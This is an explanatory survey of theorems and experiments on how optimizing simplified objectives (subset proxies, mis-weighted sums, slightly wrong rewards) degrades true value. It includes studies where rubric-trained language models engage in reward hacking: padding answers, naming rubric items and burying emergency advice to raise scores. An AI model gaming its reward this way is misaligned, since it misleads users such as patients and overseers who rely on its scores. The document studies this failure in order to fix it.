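McClelland's calculations all assume that the true utility is a weighted sum and that only the weights are uncertain. In the clinic, the problem is the weighted sum itself. Equal weights fit best, but they leave every split of the budget tied. With any other positive weights, the optimizer spends the whole budget on either nurses or beds.

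## What has been proved about maximizing a simplified objective?

In the clinic example, a weighted sum predicted the number of patients well, but the optimizer maximizing it spent the whole budget on nurses. One example can't show how general this problem is, but researchers have proved several theorems about it. The results depend on how the proxy is wrong. A subset proxy leaves out some attributes that matter. A tradeoff proxy rises with every attribute that matters, but trades them off differently from the true utility function.

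### Leaving attributes out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a simple model to study subset proxies. A person cares about L attributes, each measured by a number, and wants more of each. A robot receives a proxy that covers fewer than L of them. It gradually changes the world, moving only through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as possible. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0 and no attribute is below its lower bound. The cost function C rises with every attribute, so the attributes compete for the same limited resources.

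Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard.

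Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two attributes at 7 each, so true utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, true utility rises until all four attributes reach 5, for a total of 20. The system continues because the proxy can still rise. If no attribute can fall below 0, it stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0, for a total of about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that true utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy covers. True utility is a plain sum in this example, so the loss comes entirely from leaving attributes out.

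Their first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If a missing attribute were still above its lower bound, the robot could reduce it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then go up, so the state could not have been final.

Neth points out that this proof requires the proxy to rise with its attributes but doesn't require true utility to do so. The proof therefore also covers proxies that are merely correlated with what matters. Suppose only x matters, but an analyst uses y as the proxy because the two have usually risen together. If x and y compete for resources, maximizing y drives x to its minimum, however strongly the two were correlated in past data.

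The assumption that all attributes compete is strong. If politeness takes none of a clinic's resources, for example, an optimizer has no reason to reduce it, even if the proxy leaves it out. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, commented that the assumptions about everything increasing in each attribute were "doing a lot of work". The model also excludes attributes that are good in some circumstances and bad in others, such as treatment in the care plan.

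### When the loss has no limit

An attribute at its lower bound may be only a small problem, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask when the loss can be arbitrarily large. Their condition, which ignores the attributes' lower bounds, is that for every utility level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that every state far enough away is either infeasible or worth less than u.

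Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither attribute can be negative, and the constraint is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. If the proxy is x alone, the optimizer reduces y to 0 and raises x to about 4.25, so utility is also 4.25. If y could fall to −10, x would rise only to about 4.32 and utility would be −5.7. Each further unit of reduction in y would lower utility by about one point because x would barely rise, so utility could fall without limit if y had no lower bound.

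The second theorem states that the compactness condition holds exactly when this can happen with every subset proxy. For any level u, maximizing the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower, if some missing attribute has a low enough lower bound. The reason is that compactness ensures a highest proxy score among the feasible states worth at least u. From a state with that score, the robot can score still higher by reducing a missing attribute and raising one that the proxy includes. The new state must be worth less than u, because no feasible state worth at least u scores that high.

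Diminishing returns are a common reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, the cost of another unit never falls below some positive minimum, and the utility gained per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

### Neth's two balance conditions

Neth argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it does not guarantee that maximizing a proxy does any harm. The example satisfies the condition, but whether maximizing x is harmful depends on where the optimizer starts:

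| Starting state | Utility at the start | Utility after maximizing x |
|---|---|---|
| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 4.25 |
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 4.25 |

From the second starting state, maximizing the proxy leads to an improvement, because y can't fall far enough to outweigh the gain in x. The theorem only implies that the result would be bad if the lower bound were low enough.

The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. For example, replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾) ranks all states in the same order but keeps utility between 0 and 1. The optimizer still ends in the same state, and the person likes that state no better, but the condition no longer holds.

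Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one missing attribute is above its minimum. The first theorem then implies that maximizing the proxy cannot lead to any of these states. Actual Balance requires that some missing attribute starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state where this attribute is at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximizing the proxy then leaves the person worse off than doing nothing.

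Minimal Balance holds for both starting states in the table because the best state has y at 3.32. Actual Balance holds only for the first, because the highest feasible utility with y at 0 is 4.25, which is below the first state's utility of 6 but above the second's utility of 4.

Assuming Actual Balance is close to assuming the conclusion, since it directly rules out the possibility that more of the measured attributes could make up for losing the missing one. But people may be able to judge whether it holds without knowing any utilities, because they need only a comparison with the present state, not a complete ranking. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. Actual Balance holds if the department's current papers have some significance and no number of papers could compensate for every paper being as insignificant as possible.

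### A dilemma for optimization

These results are the basis of Neth's dilemma between a true utility function that is too complicated to use and a proxy that misdirects optimization. The proxies are narrow utility functions, which cover only a few of the things that matter, such as money. Maximizing one eventually does harm if Actual Balance holds.

The theorems describe where the optimizer eventually ends up, but they don't show how soon true utility starts to fall. Neth accepts that a proxy can improve things for a while, as it did in the online content example. The dilemma also depends on how much utility we would have to sacrifice to find and maximize the true utility function. Neth defines the ideal proxy loss as the difference between the highest feasible utility and the utility that the proxy leads to, which is about 2.4 in the happiness and beauty example. Finding and maximizing the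 true function is worth doing if it would sacrifice less utility than this. When the true function is intractable, however, doing so could require decades of computing.

A tractable objective also does not have to be narrow in Neth's sense. For example, a sum can include a term for every attribute that matters, in which case the theorems about missing attributes do not apply. Neth mentions proxies that have the right attributes and a simpler formula, but does not model them.

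### Including everything but trading it off wrongly

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They assume that people's values are a continuous function of several attributes and increase with each one. Training gives an AI system a proxy that is also continuous and increases with each of the same attributes. The system then optimizes the world for the proxy with increasing power, which concentrates probability on states of the world that score close to the proxy's maximum.

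Their theorem applies when the set of feasible attribute combinations is bounded. For any level η below the highest feasible value, there is a tradeoff proxy that guarantees a true value of η or less in the limit if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier has a true value of η or less. This is the frontier of the set's closure, which adds any missing boundary points, because an optimizer can get arbitrarily close to them.

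Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that runs a restaurant. It has reliable data on both attributes its owners care about, the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. With a fixed budget, buying better ingredients means serving fewer meals. Suppose meals m and satisfaction q each range from 0 to 10, the budget allows any combination with m² + q² ≤ 100, and the owners' true utility is m + q + mq. The best plan sets both m and q to about 7.1, for a utility of about 64. Utility on the frontier is lowest at its two ends, where it is 10. According to the theorem, maximizing some tradeoff proxy therefore guarantees a utility of no more than 10, and no tradeoff proxy guarantees anything lower.

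One such proxy is m + 0.04q². It rises with both meals and satisfaction, but it reaches its highest feasible score, 10, when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero. The balanced plan scores about 9.1.

One direction of the proof is simple. A proxy that rises with every attribute can reach its maximum only on the frontier, because from any other point the optimizer could improve one attribute without worsening the rest. So if every frontier point is worth more than η, the point that maximizes the proxy must be too.

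For the other direction, choose a frontier point worth η or less. No other feasible point is at least as good on every attribute, so there is empty space beyond the chosen point. Cross and colleagues construct a surface that passes through this space and touches the feasible set only at the chosen point. Moving along the surface to improve one attribute always worsens another. They define a state's proxy score as the amount that, when subtracted from every attribute, puts the state on the surface. The chosen point scores zero, and all other feasible states lie below the surface and have negative scores, so the chosen point is the unique maximum. In the restaurant example, the curve m = 10 − 0.04q² can serve as the surface.

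The shape of the feasible set therefore determines how much harm a tradeoff proxy can do. If one outcome is best on every attribute, the frontier consists of that outcome alone and maximizing any tradeoff proxy leads to it, which is why the clinic's sum did no harm without a budget. At the other extreme, the worst feasible state can be on the frontier only if every other state is better than it on some attributes and worse on others. Cross and colleagues consider both shapes unnatural, so they expect most cases to fall in between.

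The theorem proves that a bad proxy exists, which is much weaker than showing that a designer is likely to choose it. In the restaurant, the equally weighted sum m + q is also a tradeoff proxy, and it selects the best plan. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how likely the bad proxies are. Estimating this would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. They suggest one that favours simple functions, but a function's probability would depend heavily on how one measures simplicity.

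The theorem also does not cover some misstructured objectives. If a patient refuses treatment, including it makes the care plan worse, so true utility does not rise with every attribute. A sum that rewards treatment is then not a tradeoff proxy, and nothing ensures that maximizing it produces a sensible compromise.

### Agreeing almost everywhere

Cross and colleagues also study proxies that match people's values in most states. In one example, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 to turning only one train, 0.4 to turning only the other, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. If a proxy matches the first three values but gives the crash a value of 1, maximizing it leads to the crash.

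More generally, suppose people value none of the N possible states at the maximum of 1. If training guarantees only that the proxy is wrong in at most one state, the proxy can still lead to the worst state. With 20 switches, such a proxy could be right in 1,048,575 of 1,048,576 states. If people value some states at 1, a proxy generally has to be wrong in each of those states and one more before it is certain to lead to the worst.

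Cross and colleagues prove that when states vary continuously, no limit on the size and frequency of errors, however strict, rules out every catastrophic proxy. They take the true value function and add a narrow spike at its lowest point, so that the worst state gets the highest score. If the spike is narrow enough, a random test will almost never detect it. This is an extreme version of the earlier point that a small average error guarantees little about the maximum. Cross and colleagues concede that their proxy is not a natural one.

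### Outcomes that no weights select

A weighted sum can miss some options on the Pareto frontier, whatever the weights. Suppose a patient can take one of three drugs. The first scores 10 for pain relief and 0 for alertness, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 and 4. All three are on the Pareto frontier, because none is at least as good as another on both attributes. A patient who needs some of each would choose the third. But with weights w and 1 − w, the third drug always gets 4 points and one of the others always gets at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third.

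On a graph of the two attributes, outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximizing the sum means moving this line outwards, without changing its slope, as far as it can go while still touching a feasible outcome. The outcomes it touches there are always on the boundary of the convex hull, the shape that a rubber band would form around the feasible outcomes. The third drug lies in a dent between the other two, so the line passes it before reaching at least one of them.

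*ParetoChat* (2026) gives the standard terms. A frontier point is "supported" if some set of weights can select it and "unsupported" otherwise. McClelland was counting supported points when he found that only three of the 80 bullets could be the best choice under some set of weights.

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on the design of mechanical structures, states the general results. Maximizing the sum always leads to a frontier point if all the weights are positive. The converse requires convexity. If the feasible results and everything worse than them form a set without dents, every frontier point is optimal under some weights, though some of those weights may be zero. This condition fails in many applications. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, describes a frontier that curves inwards along its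 whole length, so that a weighted sum can select only its two ends. The clinic's straight frontier is the borderline case.

Two papers apply this result to AI. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses it to criticize training language models on rewards with fixed weights. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that a weighted sum lets a gain in one value make up for a loss in another, so it cannot preserve priorities that should never give way.

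The limit depends on what the optimizer can choose. If it can toss a coin between the first two drugs, the expected scores are 5 for pain relief and 5 for alertness, which looks better than the third drug. Randomizing fills in every dent when only expected scores matter. But the patient still gets just one of the two drugs, and so has either no pain relief or no alertness. Randomizing therefore helps only if people don't care which levels of pain relief and alertness occur together, which is the assumption behind additive independence.

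The limit also applies only to sums that are linear in the scores. If the analyst adds the square roots of the scores instead, the third drug gets 2 + 2 = 4 and the others get about 3.2 each, so the sum selects the third. An additive function with suitably curved scales can therefore select a compromise that no weighting of the original scales can select. But the analyst has to choose the curves correctly, and people's values may not fit any additive function.

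### Small errors in a reward

Even when adding up rewards is the right approach, a slight error in one reward can have severe consequences. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this with an example that has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal has a reward of −1, and the terminal goal has a large reward M. From the common state, the program reaches the instrumental goal with only a small probability ε at each step. It can then stay there or move to the terminal goal, which always leads back to the common state. People want the program to earn the highest average reward over time.

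Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A program that always moves on has an average reward of

ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) ≈ 0.97.

Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of 1 instead of −1, an error of only 2 points on a scale from −1 to 100. By this measure, moving on averages about 0.99 and staying at the instrumental goal averages 1. The optimizer therefore stays there indefinitely, and its true average is −1, the lowest possible.

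This type of error could easily arise, because people value a means partly for what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues represent the mistake as a mixture. Apart from scale and an added constant, the proxy reward is

(1 − β)r + βV,

where r is the true reward, V is the relative value of a state, counting the rewards expected to follow it, and β measures how far the designer has confused the two. In the example with M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a β of 3% is enough to keep the optimizer at the instrumental goal. The theorem is that for any fixed minimum β above zero, however small, the same thing happens once M is large enough and ε small enough.

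A common method of learning rewards from people's choices can produce this error. The method assumes that people compare only the rewards they have just seen, but they may also consider what will happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if they do so when comparing single steps, the method can learn V instead of r. They also describe a program that learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. It climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top, where the learned reward was high.

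Van Roy (2025) explains the result geometrically in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*. Each policy is a point that represents the share of time the program spends in each state. Because the program can visit the terminal goal only rarely, the feasible points form a very flat triangle. The reward defines a direction, and the optimizer picks the corner of the triangle that lies furthest in that direction. In a flat triangle, turning the direction slightly can move the optimum to a distant corner. For the same reason, the clinic's budget moved from beds to nurses when the weight on nurses changed from 0.49 to 0.51.

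The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures when states with high rewards are hard to revisit and a low-reward step towards them is easy to repeat, but they leave a general theorem to future work.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about people's preferences a fixed objective must contain before a highly capable optimizer can safely maximize it. They define catastrophe as an average result below a chosen threshold. That threshold can be no higher than the value of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences, so a catastrophe is worse than the average result of an AI system that is useless but mostly harmless.

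In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. Let s be the probability that an outcome is safe, v the average value that the objective has to secure, and p the probability that any given outcome turns out to be attainable. If v is greater than s, the objective must contain at least

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

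bits of information about people's preferences. The part in brackets reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. If each has a one in a million chance, the objective needs enough information to handle about a million different possibilities.

Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, v is one half and p is one in a million. The part in brackets is then about 2.3 bits, so the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. That is less than 300 kilobytes, but people supplying it through yes/no questions would have to answer at least 2.3 million of them. If p were one in a trillion, they would have to answer at least 2.3 trillion.

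Marklund and colleagues expect realistic numbers to be far larger. They suggest that, for an AI system that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion that a safe objective would need a prohibitive amount of information depends on such estimates as well as on the theorem.

The bound also depends on assuming that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Structured objectives rely on the opposite assumption. If people's values were a sum over 30 yes/no attributes, a few dozen numbers would determine the value of all billion or so outcomes, and the bound would not apply. Marklund and colleagues consider a generalization in which outcomes fall into known groups, with the same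 value within each group and independent values across groups. They argue that this may hardly reduce the bound, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. But this generalization does not cover a sum, which connects the values of all outcomes, including very different ones.

The bound therefore applies best to people whose values have little structure. If their values have a simple structure and the analyst has identified it correctly, the bound gives no reason to expect a catastrophe. A separate question is what happens when people's values only partly fit the simple structure an analyst assumes.

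### Proxies chosen because they are tractable

None of these theorems assumes that the designer chose the proxy to make optimization feasible. Cross and colleagues allow any continuous tradeoff proxy, including ones that would be very hard to maximize. Restricting proxies to sums would not exclude the bad ones, since the restaurant's proxy, m + 0.04q², is a sum.

A similar sum exists whenever the number of feasible outcomes is finite. It gives each outcome one point for every attribute on which it does at least as well as the worst outcome on the frontier, plus a tiny bonus for every improvement, so that the score rises with each attribute. Only that worst frontier outcome gets all the points, because any other outcome that did so would be at least as good on every attribute and better on one, and no feasible outcome can be. The proxy is additive and easy to evaluate, and it selects the worst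 point on the frontier. But an analyst would have little reason to choose these scores.

The town that voted on a library, a pool and a bus line provides a more natural example. Added up over its three residents, and including the tax for building all three projects, utility is

8l + 8p + 8b − 30lpb.

An analyst who asked about each project separately would get the sum 8l + 8p + 8b. It is exactly right for seven of the eight possible outcomes. The sum is highest for the eighth, building everything, which it puts at 24 points when the true total is −6, the lowest of all. If there were 20 projects and the tax applied only to building all of them, the sum could be right for all but one of more than a million outcomes and still be highest for the worst one.

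The error in the train example came from an odd value in the proxy, whereas the town's proxy is regular and the residents' values contain an exception. Simple objectives are prone to this second kind of failure because a simple formula leaves out exceptions. An optimizer that looks for extreme combinations may also be especially likely to find these exceptions, since extreme combinations often exhaust budgets or cause side effects to add up.

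To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to study typical errors as well as the worst possible ones. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) begins to do this by considering only the options whose proxy score exceeds some cutoff, then raising the cutoff. As very large errors become more common relative to very large true values, further optimization goes from helpful to useless to harmful. To apply this result to tractable objectives, researchers would have to work out how errors are distributed when they fit a particular simple form to values that don't have it.

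In the care plan, treatment and consent jointly add 18 points that no sum can represent. For any sum, the absolute errors on the four combinations of treatment and consent must therefore total at least 18 points, so at least one error must be 4.5 points or more. The sum fitted to a sample of patients had errors of 0.9, 0.9, 8.1 and 8.1, which total exactly 18, so different weights could move error from some patients to others but could not reduce the total.

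However, an unavoidable error does not always lead to a bad choice. In Bacchus and Grove's example, having both health and wealth adds 2 points beyond what each adds separately, so every sum must be wrong by at least half a point somewhere. But any sum with positive weights still correctly selects having both when that is feasible. In the care plan, by contrast, no sum gives the right treatment choice for every patient.

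A general theorem would have to distinguish these two cases, so it could not depend only on the size of the interactions that the proxy omits. It would also need assumptions about which outcomes are feasible, how the analyst selects a proxy of the chosen form, whether by fitting it to a sample or by asking questions, and how thoroughly the optimizer searches. The theorem would then give the expected loss, or at least a lower bound. For the care plan, the derivation takes only a few lines because only one decision can go wrong when the sum is maximized. With 30 attributes and a budget, a missing interaction can change many decisions at once, and calculating the loss requires knowing the best feasible outcome under the true utility function, which may be intractable to find.

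## What happened when language models were trained on sums of criteria?

Even without such a theorem, researchers can measure the loss in particular settings. They have done this for language models trained on rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for scoring an answer. The score is usually a weighted sum, and researchers can check the trained model's answers against standards that were not in the rubric.

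### A checklist as a reward

Developers can train a language model on maths or code by checking its answers automatically. Medical advice and essays usually allow no such check, so many developers use rubric-based reinforcement learning instead. Suppose a user describes chest pain. The rubric for this question might include telling the user to call an ambulance, listing possible causes and explaining what tests to expect. A second language model, the judge, reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. If sᵢ is 1 when the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight, the reward is usually

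R = (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) / W,

where W is the sum of the positive weights. Criteria with negative weights describe things to avoid, and a total below 0 or above 1 counts as 0 or 1.

Training raises this reward by trial and error. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question. Each update makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

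Except at its limits, R is an additive objective with one yes/no attribute per criterion. It assumes additive independence, so meeting a criterion earns the same number of points whatever else the answer contains. Rubric writers may not intend this. The rubric-writing instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early work on the method, describe an "essential" criterion as one whose "omission invalidates the response". In a weighted sum, an answer that omits it only loses some points, and can make up for them by meeting other criteria. The weighted sum was still in use in late 2026, for example in *MetaRubric* (2026), which studies the separate problem of whether judges keep giving credit after the evidence a criterion requires has been removed.

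Over-optimization is an older problem. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed that training too hard against a learned reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, eventually makes the answers worse. Other researchers later found the same problem in methods that learn directly from people's preferences. They also found that combining several reward models reduces over-optimization but does not eliminate it.

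### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether the sum itself causes harm. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medical questions with rubrics of about 30 criteria each. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Coverage is the weighted score on criteria specific to each question, the kind of score that training optimizes. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that were held out from training. These criteria assess whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, such as whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

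After 300 training steps, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The researchers repeated the training three times at each size and saw the same pattern each time. Most of the decline came early. When they retrained the smaller model and tested it during training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

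The trained model's answers were also about four times as long. One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for this case. One of them warns against referrals so wordy that they distract the user from seeking care. In another case, the model didn't advise calling 911 until more than 2,000 characters into its answer.

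To check whether the decline depended on the physicians' criteria, the researchers had two judge models compare pairs of answers without a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's medical answers in 66% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose them in 94%.

### Why easy criteria win

If the model meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, its expected reward is the weighted sum of these probabilities divided by W. Raising any pᵢ by one percentage point adds wᵢ/W points out of 100, regardless of how difficult the criterion is or what else the answer gets right. A reminder to drink water can earn the same reward as a correct decision about urgency, even though it requires almost none of the clinical reasoning that the decision does. Training tends to improve performance on the easier criteria first.

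The researchers confirmed this incentive without training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed the reward by only 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Neither effect can be distinguished from noise, because rewording an answer without changing its meaning also moved the reward by about one point. An answer could therefore lose its most important advice, name one more rubric item, and still score higher.

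A sum with positive weights lets a high score on one criterion compensate for a low score on another. Here, extra information makes up for a missed decision, just as the benefit of treatment made up for the lack of consent in the care plan.

### Grouping the same criteria

If compensation causes the problem, changing how the reward combines the criteria should help, even without rewording them. The researchers sorted each rubric's criteria into two to five groups. An answer earned a group's credit, equal to the combined weight of its criteria, only if it met all of them. This makes the reward a generalized additive function over non-overlapping groups, in which criteria interact within a group but not between groups.

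Suppose the criteria hold independently. For criterion i in group k, the expected reward now rises with pᵢ at the rate

(weight of group k / total weight) × (product of the other pⱼ in the group).

For example, a rubric might have 12 equally weighted criteria, three of which form a group about emergencies. The model recommends emergency care 10% of the time, lists warning signs 90% of the time and says what to do while waiting 90% of the time. Under the plain sum, raising any of these rates by ten percentage points adds 0.83 points out of 100. Under grouping, the three criteria earn points only when all are met. The same increase for emergency care then adds 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or about 2.0 points, because the other two criteria are usually met. For warning signs, it adds 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 10, or about 0.2 points. Grouping therefore rewards the model most for improving on the criterion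 it usually misses.

With the original wording, grouping raised appropriateness after training to 34.9, which recovers about a third of the loss. Asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one overall score raised it to 36.7, or nearly 40% of the loss. The researchers' own method, ProRubric, reached 36.8. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which names something that makes the answer fail the group whatever else it contains, such as delaying urgent care. These are the main results for the smaller model:

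| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
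| Sum, with a strong penalty for changing the model | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Sum, with one added criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric, with one added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the original criteria is the cleanest test of how combining criteria differently affects the result, because the criteria themselves stay the same. A judge giving an overall score can take account of faults that no criterion mentions, and ProRubric's failure clauses add new requirements. These two methods may therefore have helped by covering what the original criteria left out, as well as by keeping high scores on some criteria from making up for low scores on others.

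A version of ProRubric that allowed partial credit for each group scored 36.3, about the same as the strict version, so the results don't show that people's values are strictly all-or-nothing within each group. None of the better rewards scores each criterion alone and then adds up the results.

They also led to higher coverage than the plain sum did. Coverage is itself a weighted sum, so the plain sum was not the best reward even for raising that kind of score, although the researchers measured coverage on new questions and with a different judge.

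### Other possible causes

The trained model's long answers probably don't fully explain its low appropriateness score. Halving the maximum length made its answers 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1. In another test, the researchers gave the model trained with the sum and the one trained with ProRubric the same limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric model's answers in 83% of the medical comparisons that had a winner.

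The weights might also have been wrong. The researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests. Appropriateness was still only 25.3. This was one revision, so other weights might do better, but the result fits the argument that reweighting a sum cannot stop high scores on some criteria from making up for low scores on others.

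Developers often use a KL penalty to discourage a model from moving far from its original behaviour. Weak penalties left appropriateness at 25.8 and 27.9. A stronger one raised it to 49.3, but coverage fell to 28.4 and the answers became almost as short as before training, so the penalty worked mainly by preventing the model from learning. ProRubric did better at the intermediate setting, with appropriateness of 48.0 and coverage of 30.5. The researchers had predicted in advance that ProRubric would lead training on the sum by at least five points under the strongest penalty, but it led by 4.3.

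The training data do not seem to be to blame either. When the researchers trained the model to imitate example answers from the same collection of rubrics, without a reward, appropriateness rose to 66.3. Each example was the best of six answers according to its rubric score, so picking the highest-scoring of a few answers did not do the damage that repeated training did. But the examples may have been better answers to begin with.

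Appropriateness scores fell whichever judge was used, but the size of the fall varied. GPT-5.6-luna gave the untrained model 33.7, the model trained on the sum 14.4, and the one trained on groups 22.4. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the fall was much smaller, from 78.0 to 69.8. Developers who test a model with a judge from that family could therefore miss most of the loss.

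### Where grouping falls short

ProRubric recovered less than 40% of the loss and scored 36.8 on appropriateness, far below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers describe this as a tradeoff, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that meet few of the specific criteria. But ProRubric's reward is still a sum across groups, so a model can make up for failing one group by satisfying others. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

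Grouping also did little to protect the most important advice in the tests before training. Deleting that advice lowered the score by only 0.8 points with the original criteria in groups and 2.2 points with ProRubric, probably because the untrained model's answers already failed many groups, and a group that has already failed can't lose more points. The main improvements were that naming an item no longer earned a reward under plain grouping, and that recommending an unnecessary test lowered the score by 5.8 points under ProRubric.

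Models, rather than physicians, applied the physicians' criteria to score appropriateness. The researchers compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgements with more than 60,000 labels by physicians. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.62 and the average physician scored 0.65. The gap was wider for complex responses, where the model scored 0.45 and the average physician scored 0.57. When judging without a rubric, the two judges disagreed about whether ProRubric's medical answers were better than the untrained model's.

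Results also varied by subject. The researchers trained separate models for four kinds of task and judged each on four general criteria, such as whether the answer suits the user and avoids needless material. Appropriateness changed as follows, compared with the untrained model:

| Task | Sum of criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
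| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Training on a sum clearly improved results in writing, and the researchers do not know why. In dialogue, changing only how the criteria were aggregated removed most of the loss, based on one training run with groups and three with an overall score. In science, neither change recovered more than 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Many science criteria require a derivation, so a model can't satisfy them just by naming an item. It can still raise its score by adding correct material that nobody asked for, which makes the answer less focused.

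These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the subject, because the rubrics also differed. The science rubrics had about 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the others had 27 to 32, all with positive weights. The judges also disagreed about whether the science answers had become worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the answers of the model trained on the sum in 262 of 300 comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained model's answers.

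### Missing criteria or the wrong structure?

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already reported rubric scores rising as answers got worse, but they blamed incomplete rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. In the medical run with their more accurate training judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

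Their rubrics gave 90.2% of the weight to criteria that rewarded including something, and only 8.6% to checking that claims were true or that the answer avoided something. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. On this account, the rubric is a subset proxy. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, because they did not add the missing criteria and train again.

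*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes such a test. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Its weight was between a sixth and a third of the total, depending on the number of groups. With the plain sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria did. With ProRubric, it raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1.

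Both explanations are therefore partly right. Grouping the same criteria helped, so structure matters, and adding a criterion to the original sum also helped, so omissions matter too. The combined improvement is nearly the sum of the two separate ones, which suggests that the changes mostly address different faults. But the added criterion covers almost the same things as the physicians' criteria, so its benefit here may be larger than a developer could expect from guessing what a rubric lacks. Even with both changes, appropriateness stayed 11 points below the untrained model's.

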